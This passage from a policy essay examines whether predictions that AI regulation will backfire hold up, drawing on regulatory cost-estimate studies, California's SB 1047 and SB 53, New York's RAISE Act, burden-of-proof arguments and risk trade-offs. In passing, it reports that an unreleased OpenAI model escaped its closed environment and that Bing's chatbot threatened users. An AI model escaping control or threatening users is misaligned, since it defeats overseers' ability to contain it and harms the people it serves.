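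The largest errors can be underestimates. In 2013, the cost of a federal rule on renewable fuels, measured by the price of the credits fuel companies had to buy, exceeded the official estimate by as much as 1,400%, partly because regulators had counted on advanced biofuels that were slow to arrive. Credit prices are an upper limit on the cost and reflected some speculation, but Morgenstern reports that typical prices were also well above the estimate.

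Forecasts from industry have a worse record. Simpson cites a study of 12 rules by Hart Hodges, in which the advance estimate was too high every time and more than double the later figure in 11 cases. In an earlier draft of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson objected that Hodges had sometimes compared one advance estimate with another and had not dealt properly with baselines. Still, firms that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. Harrington and his colleagues note in the draft that the incentive is reversed for public works such as railways, where the officials and contractors who make the estimates usually want the project approved, and costs tend to exceed the forecast.

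*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules to find out why estimates go wrong. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency expected. For example, the EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet a standard for rebuilt engines, but they rebuilt only 6% of the engines, perhaps putting off the work to avoid the cost. The agency also misjudged the baseline for eight of the 13 rules. Misjudging the baseline was also the main problem in the dispute over cost forecasts for the EU's AI Act.

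This record supports a modest discount on industry's estimates of the cost of complying with an AI law, and a wide margin of error on all such estimates, whoever makes them. It offers little guidance on the harms that critics of AI rules fear most. The 1999 draft lists slower innovation and discouraged investment among the effects that official cost estimates leave out, and its own comparisons leave them out too. No comparison in these reviews tested whether regulators could predict that a rule would lead a rival to race.

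### Predictions about American AI laws

The best-known predictions of harm from an American AI bill concerned California's SB 1047. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

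OpenAI warned in a letter to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, predicted that it would hurt open-source developers and university researchers. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless, because the bill applied to any company that did business in the state. He was right that a company could not have avoided the duties by moving its office, but someone could still have founded a company elsewhere and stayed out of the Californian market.

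Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can observe what it would have done. If he had signed it, many people would have blamed it for the rise of Chinese open models, which happened anyway, and the critics could have seemed right. Supporters can't confirm their prediction either. They expected the bill to make catastrophes less likely, and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed environment less than two years after the veto. But the escape doesn't show that the bill's testing and shutdown duties would have prevented it.

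In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or impose SB 1047's broad duty of care. Critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still warned that it could slow innovation, squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Critics had said that developers might keep their best models out of New York, but the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, expected them to stay because the burden was light and the state's economy is large.

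| Prediction | What would count as evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California | Departures beyond those from similar states | Nobody can test it |
| SB 53 would slow frontier AI | Slower progress than expected without the law | No visible slowdown |
| SB 53 would squeeze out start-ups | Fewer new or growing AI companies than in similar states | Too early |
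| SB 53 would bring dangers to light | Reports to the state that companies would have kept private | Too early |
| RAISE would keep models out of New York | A model on sale in other states but not there | The law takes effect in January 2027 |

Critics did worst on the second prediction. After SB 53 took effect, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at roughly the same rate, and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models from San Francisco. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and progress might have been faster without the law. But a large slowdown was unlikely, because SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did. For the same reason, the lack of a slowdown is no evidence that a stricter law such as SB 1047 would have been harmless.

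Damage to start-ups would take longer to appear. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most new companies will not be subject to them for years, if ever. Companies approaching that revenue would be better to study, since the French study found its effect in firms with 49 employees, just below the legal threshold.

Supporters can't claim success yet either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several safety problems in 2026, but they had also disclosed problems before SB 53, and the public can't tell which of the 2026 disclosures the law prompted. The state is due to publish annual summaries of reported incidents starting in January 2027. If the first summary includes serious incidents that companies had not made public, that would support the prediction that the law reveals dangers. If it doesn't, that could be because few incidents happened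 or because companies didn't report them.

RAISE should provide a clearer test. If a company sells a model in 49 states but not in New York, the law is a likely reason, because almost everything else that affects the release is the same in every state.

### When does a past case support a prediction?

A precedent can make a prediction worse if the new case differs in the things that mattered. The 1999 draft by Harrington and colleagues recounts that French engineers who had worked on the Suez Canal badly underestimated what it would take to dig one through Panama in the 1880s. For claims about racing and proliferation, the things that matter most are who the rule binds, what they can do instead, how their rivals learn and how long the rule lasts.

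| | Limits on stem-cell funding | 2007 export rule | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | American scientists with federal grants | American exporters, and through them Chinese importers | Companies at or near the frontier |
| What they can do instead | Find state or private money | Invent their own versions, or buy from Chinese suppliers | Carry on research with older models |
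| How rivals learn | Published papers and joint projects | Working out how foreign goods are made | Copying methods and training on released models |
| How long it lasts | August 2001 to March 2009 | No fixed end | 60 to 90 days for each model at first |

The size and wealth of the organizations a rule binds can completely change its effect. A prediction about a few enormous AI companies should therefore rely more on evidence from the richest universities, which coped well with the limits on stem-cell funding, than on evidence from the average laboratory or app developer.

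The hardest of the four to know in advance is what people can do instead. Economists at the EPA could draw on engineers, industry data and known technologies, and firms still usually surprised them. A company under Amodei's waiting period might keep improving its older model, divide its research differently between projects, or train new models more often in smaller steps. Each response would change how much the wait delayed progress, so a forecast that assumes only one is probably too confident.

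Whether slowing one developer slows its rivals depends on how those rivals learn. Foreign stem-cell scientists could read American papers, but they did not need American results to run their own experiments. Chinese AI developers depend more directly on American models, so neither the stem-cell study nor the 2007 rule can show how they would respond to a slower leader. During the wait, the company could sell its new model but could not yet use it to develop a successor, while a rival might train on the model's outputs. If the company's defences against copying were weak, it would then lose more of its lead than it would under a delay that also kept the model off the market.

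How long a rule lasts matters because people need time to adapt. American stem-cell research recovered while the policy was still in force, so a study that stopped in 2003 would have suggested a lasting loss, and one that began in 2005 would have found little harm. A rival can't build a chip industry during a single 90-day wait, but it might invest in one if it expected years of such waits. Predictions should therefore include when the harm would appear and how long it would last.

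A match on all four points would give good reason to expect an effect in the same direction, though its size would remain uncertain. Fraas and colleagues recommend that governments plan a rule's evaluation when they adopt it, because the necessary data are often missing later. For the waiting period, governments would record each company's planned training dates, testing time and research staff before the law took effect, and would also ask critics and supporters by then to write down how they expect those figures to change.

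## Who has to prove what?

Critics and supporters of an AI rule can accept the same studies and still disagree about whether to pass it, because they disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Nobody has measured how Beijing would respond to a law that slowed American developers, and critics tend to treat that uncertainty as a reason to hold back. Nobody has measured how likely those developers are to cause a catastrophe either, and supporters treat that as a reason to act.

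Some people put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule, and others put it on whoever develops a risky technology. Still others put it on neither, and compare the harm they expect if the rule is adopted with the harm they expect if it isn't.

Suppose everyone agrees that a rule has a 30% chance of doing good and a 70% chance of doing harm. If its proposer must show that it would probably help, it fails. If developers must show that it is unnecessary, it passes, because a 30% chance of being useful is well above zero. People who compare expected harms also need to know the amounts. If the rule would do 10 units of good or 2 units of harm, it is worth passing, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. If the harm would be 5 units, it is not, since the result is −0.5. In general, the rule is worth passing if

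chance of doing good > possible harm ÷ (possible harm + possible good),

which is 17% in the first case and 33% in the second. A burden of proof can therefore stand in for a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

Nora Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. This standard is reasonable for laws that are costly and hard to repeal, but it favours inaction on dangers that are hard to measure in advance.

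Putting the burden on developers is one form of the precautionary principle. According to AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with Bronwyn Howell, the principle allows a company to release a product with guardrails that keep any harm small, but it assumes that we know which harms to look for. The makers of a medicine know that it may harm the people who take it, while the makers of a general AI model face a much longer list of possible harms and can never prove that the list is complete. A strict demand for proof of safety would also block most AI rules if it were applied to them, because no legislature can prove that a rule will not provoke a race.

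Comparing expected harms avoids both problems but needs numbers that nobody has, and people can choose numbers that suit them.

### Should regulators wait for more evidence?

Governor Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this requirement can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write about dangers, since opponents could use the documents in court.

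Casper and his colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They think weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

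By these definitions, the risk assessments and embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline are process rules, while his waiting period is a substantive rule. Someone could accept everything in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and still want better evidence before supporting the waiting period.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 rules would burden developers too much by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They concede that the information the rules produce might lead to stricter rules later, but only if it persuaded policymakers. Both answers are good for rules that require paperwork, but weaker for a review that has to finish before work can continue.

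They also point out that tobacco companies and fossil fuel interests tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence, and that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that it did not disclose. This is a good reason to check such arguments carefully, but people with a financial interest can still be right.

### Would each side accept its own standard?

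In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a demanding standard for claims that open-weight models are dangerous. Such claims should show marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models or older tools such as web search already create. A model that explains something about a dangerous virus may add little risk if anyone can already read the explanation online. The researchers assessed seven studies of misuse against a six-step framework and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six did not by themselves show an added risk, though they could still be right.

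In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, but considerable risk of people making sexual images of others without consent. The first finding dates from February 2024, long before Anthropic built Claude Mythos, so it is no guide to current models. They say their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for unforeseen dangers.

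Marginal risk is a causal effect under another name, so the same six steps apply to claims that a rule would do harm.

| Step | "Open models help attackers" | "A ban on open models would help China" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would attack, and how | Who would switch to Chinese models, and for what |
| Existing risk | Attacks that happen anyway | Chinese models already lead in new adaptations |
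| Existing defences | Spam filters and software updates | Organisations that refuse to use Chinese models |
| Evidence of added risk | Attacks that needed an open model | Users who switched because of a ban |
| Ease of new defences | AI tools that find flaws before attackers do | Cheaper access to closed American models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How fast models and defences improve | Whether China keeps releasing its best models |

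Critics of AI rules don't always meet this standard. In a letter opposing SB 1047, which Casper and colleagues quote, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress faulted the bill for focusing on hypothetical risks. They also warned that it could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Those consequences were hypothetical too, since the bill had not become law.

Supporters of regulation have similar lapses. Abiri says the case for deregulation depends on three premises: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a great deal, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. It is fair to ask critics to defend all three. But his evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and test scores are a poor guide to how many months ahead a country is. Casper and colleagues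 call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" without measuring it. They are probably right, but this is also a claim about a rule's effects, and it needs evidence too.

### Familiar arguments against reform

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman found that opponents of reform had used the same three arguments since the French Revolution. They said a reform would have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), change nothing important (futility), or endanger something people already valued (jeopardy). In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, he added a matching list of arguments that reformers use just as automatically.

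| Against reform | For reform | Versions in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| It will backfire | Doing nothing will bring disaster | A pause will start a race; without a pause AI will escape control |
| It will achieve nothing | History is on its side, so resistance is useless | Development will move abroad; strict AI laws are coming anyway |
| It will endanger an earlier gain | Old and new reforms will strengthen each other | Rules will cost America its lead; safe AI will win more customers |

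A critic can't easily argue both that a reform will backfire and that it will have no effect, and Hirschman notes that different critics usually make the two arguments. Someone who says both that companies would ignore an AI law and that the law would give China the lead has to explain how the law could slow down companies that ignore it.

Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire but doubted that they do so nearly as often as critics say. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths. He had checked one such claim himself. Most local accounts said a 1936 Colombian land reform had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. After going through the historical record, he concluded that these accounts were unfair and that the law had done some good.

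A false warning can also do damage if people act on it. Critics of England's Poor Laws said that helping the poor created more poverty, and in 1834 Parliament restricted help to deliberately harsh workhouses. The results were so bad that they discredited the argument for decades.

One of Hirschman's reasons for optimism may not apply to AI. He thought governments would usually notice and correct a policy that was backfiring, because they make policy in small, repeated steps. Although an agency could shorten Amodei's waiting period if it went badly, it could not undo a rival's decision to deploy a dangerous system.

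A familiar argument can still be true. Hirschman himself thought it remarkable that Edmund Burke had predicted as early as 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three arguments, although people often make them without any.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, suggests a more useful check, which is to ask whether an objection would apply to any law. Critics of New York's RAISE Act complained of vague terms, fines that would hurt small firms more than large ones and an understaffed state attorney general. Salib agrees these are real flaws, but every law has them to some degree, so they count against a bill only if a better one is realistically available. By the same test, "rivals won't obey our rules" is a weak objection because it applies to every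 national law, but a prediction that a four-month delay would use up a four-month lead is specific enough to check.

### When reducing one risk increases another

Critics who say that a rule would make AI more dangerous are describing what Graham and Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* calls a risk trade-off, in which a policy reduces a target risk but creates or increases a countervailing one. Tumney's review of the book, *Risk versus risk*, lists four types of trade-off, which differ in whether the kind of risk changes and whether different people bear it.

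| Type | Kind of risk | People at risk | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A company rushes its tests before a waiting period starts |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Users of a blocked chatbot switch to one that leaks their data |
| Transfer | Same | Different | A risky project moves abroad and endangers people there |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A slowdown that protects Americans from accidents leaves an ally exposed to a rival's weapons |

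Wiener (1998) reports in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* that by 1997, driver airbags in the United States had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Passenger airbags therefore saved only about five people for each person they killed, compared with nearly 80 for driver airbags. Less powerful airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could protect both. Similarly, combining a rule that slowed American AI developers with better defences against copying might help the country keep more of its lead.

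Wiener also explains why the baseline matters, using the objection that cleaning up toxic waste endangers workers. The cleanup is responsible only for the difference between that danger and the danger the same workers would have faced in other jobs. A critic who blames an AI rule for everything a rival does after it passes makes the same mistake as someone who blames the cleanup for every injury to its workers.

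Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, says that nobody knows how often trade-offs outweigh a safety measure's benefit, but that many measures, if not most, work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. Wiener is almost sure that American risk regulation had helped more than it hurt over the previous three decades, though he admits that this is hard to test because nobody can observe a different regulatory history. These are informed judgements, not measurements, but they give some reason to doubt a claim that a rule will do net harm when the only support for the claim is that side effects are possible.

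Looking for side effects also takes time and effort. Esty writes in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that American environmentalists came to see demands for risk analysis as a way to hold up regulation. Wiener answers that governments should try to minimise the combined burden of analysis and the mistakes it would have prevented. On that view, a reporting duty needs much less study in advance than a ban.

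### Does past failure predict future failure?

Critics of AI rules often cite the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, says NEPA now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so a law that environmentalists fought for has become a barrier to cutting carbon emissions. He expects AI safety campaigners to do no better, partly because many of their proposals would require approval for AI models much as NEPA does for construction.

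A reader called tlevin replied that Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA outnumber successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol, or are more relevant to AI. Tabarrok had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that campaigns for specific rules can still backfire, because the fear they spread helps people who want other, worse rules. That is possible, but as tlevin points out, some people will push for bad rules whatever safety campaigners do.

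Neither offers a representative sample of past laws, so their lists show only that laws can succeed or fail. Even the claim about NEPA needs a counterfactual. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, which also uses the law as a warning, reports that NEPA long delayed the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline and quotes a complaint that it had held up refineries too. If NEPA slowed both fossil fuels and clean energy, its net effect on emissions depends on which it slowed more, and examples of delayed solar farms can't show that.

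How well NEPA compares with AI regulation depends on the type of rule. NEPA holds up projects until a review is complete, and reviews and lawsuits can take years. A law that required a licence for each new model could work the same way. A duty to report incidents would not, because nobody has to stop work while filing a report. Amodei's waiting period would stop some work, but only for a fixed time. Opponents could not prolong it by demanding another study, although the agency could. NEPA is also a problem for Casper and colleagues' argument, because it is a process rule that still imposes heavy costs.

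Tabarrok's other main example is nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power while they raced to build weapons. But the first nuclear weapons came before the civilian industry, so rules on power stations can't have started that race. The example supports the claim that civilian AI rules would not stop a military race, but not the claim that they would backfire.

Other critics rely on imagined cases. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four stories. In one, a regulator makes a safety researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous spend her time fixing a minor fault in face recognition. In another, officials refuse computing power to a harmless safety project but approve requests from big companies and military contractors. In the third, the United States bans advanced AI research, so the research moves to other countries and the United States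 loses its influence over it. In the last, licensing eliminates open models and makes a few AI companies enormously powerful.

The author calls these stories illustrations of patterns, not predictions, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. A story can show that a harm is possible and suggest what to look for, but it can't show how likely the harm is. Vivid details make the harm seem more likely than it is. An equally good writer could write four stories in which a rule prevents a disaster.

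The first story is the easiest to test. Researchers could record how many hours safety teams spend on their own investigations and on compliance, before and after a rule takes effect, at companies it covers and at companies it doesn't. They would also need to know what the teams found in those hours. The comparison with companies the rule doesn't cover matters because, even without the rule, the manager of the researcher in the story might have told her to work on the next product instead of her investigation.

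### Who is responsible if a rival decides to race?

Some of the harms critics predict would happen only if someone other than the regulating government chose to cause them. If Congress slowed American developers and Beijing then told Chinese developers to drop their safety checks, critics would blame Congress, while supporters might say Beijing alone was responsible.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré imagine a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire to a forest, we say he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, we say the second man caused it. Hart and Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm that follows.

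On this account, Beijing would have caused the race. But the race would still be part of the law's causal effect, so legislators deciding how to vote should count a race they expect to provoke, even if someone else would deserve the blame.

The principle also has exceptions. An act done under serious threat is not fully free, and Chinese leaders might say that fear of American AI left them no choice. That would be less convincing if the Americans had just slowed down. A person may also have a duty to guard against what others will do. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable, even though the thief was guilty too. Legislators have a similar duty to consider how rivals will react, so they can be at fault for ignoring an obvious danger, though the rival is no less to blame.

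Both sides should judge developers by the same principle they apply to Congress. If Congress shares responsibility for a race that Beijing freely chooses, then a company that releases a model without safeguards shares responsibility for what criminals freely do with it. People who think only the criminal is responsible can't easily blame Congress for Beijing's choice, and supporters of strict liability for developers can't dismiss a foreseeable race as somebody else's fault.

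If legislators dropped every rule that a rival threatened to answer by racing, the rival could block American laws just by making threats. Legislators need to ask whether the rival would really carry out the threat, and whether it would race even without the rule.

### A break-even test

Critics and supporters can sometimes make progress without agreeing on who has the burden of proof, by working out how large a side effect would have to be to cancel a rule's benefit. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a serious AI accident by 4 percentage points and raises the chance that a rival takes the lead by *q* points. If the rival's lead would be half as bad as the accident, the rule does net harm only if

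0.5 × *q* > 4,

or when *q* is more than 8.

| How bad the rival's lead is | The rule does net harm if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad as the accident | 16 points |
| Half as bad | 8 points |
| Equally bad | 4 points |
| Twice as bad | 2 points |

Two people who agree that *q* is about 6 may still disagree about the rule because one cares more about the rival's lead. More research on *q* would then not help unless it changed the estimate a lot. If they agree that the lead is half as bad as an accident but disagree about whether *q* is 3 or 12, better evidence on how rivals react could settle the disagreement. The 4-point benefit needs evidence too. If the rule cut the chance of an accident by only 1 point, then with the lead still counted as half as bad, the rule would do net harm once *q* exceeded 2.

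When *q* is uncertain, the calculation uses its average. If *q* has a 75% chance of being 0 and a 25% chance of being 20, the average is 5, so the rule is worth passing despite a 25% chance that it does net harm. There is also an upper limit on *q*, since a rule could add at most 5 points if the rival already had a 95% chance of taking the lead.

A rival that took the lead might also be more likely to cause an accident, and an analyst could easily count that risk twice. If the rule cut accident risk by 6 points at American companies and raised it by 2 points abroad, the net benefit would be the 4 points in the example. That figure already accounts for the 2 points, so they should not count again as part of the harm from the rival's lead.

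For Amodei's waiting period, a rough estimate of *q* could start from the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated. Suppose there is a 12% chance that the American lead would be four months or less without the wait, including a 5% chance that China would already be ahead. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the wait would have at most a 7% chance of giving them the lead. If the wait cut the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, and a Chinese lead were half as bad as an accident, the break-even point would be 8%, just above that. A critic who accepted these figures would have to show that Chinese developers would speed up enough in response to raise the 7% by more than one percentage point.
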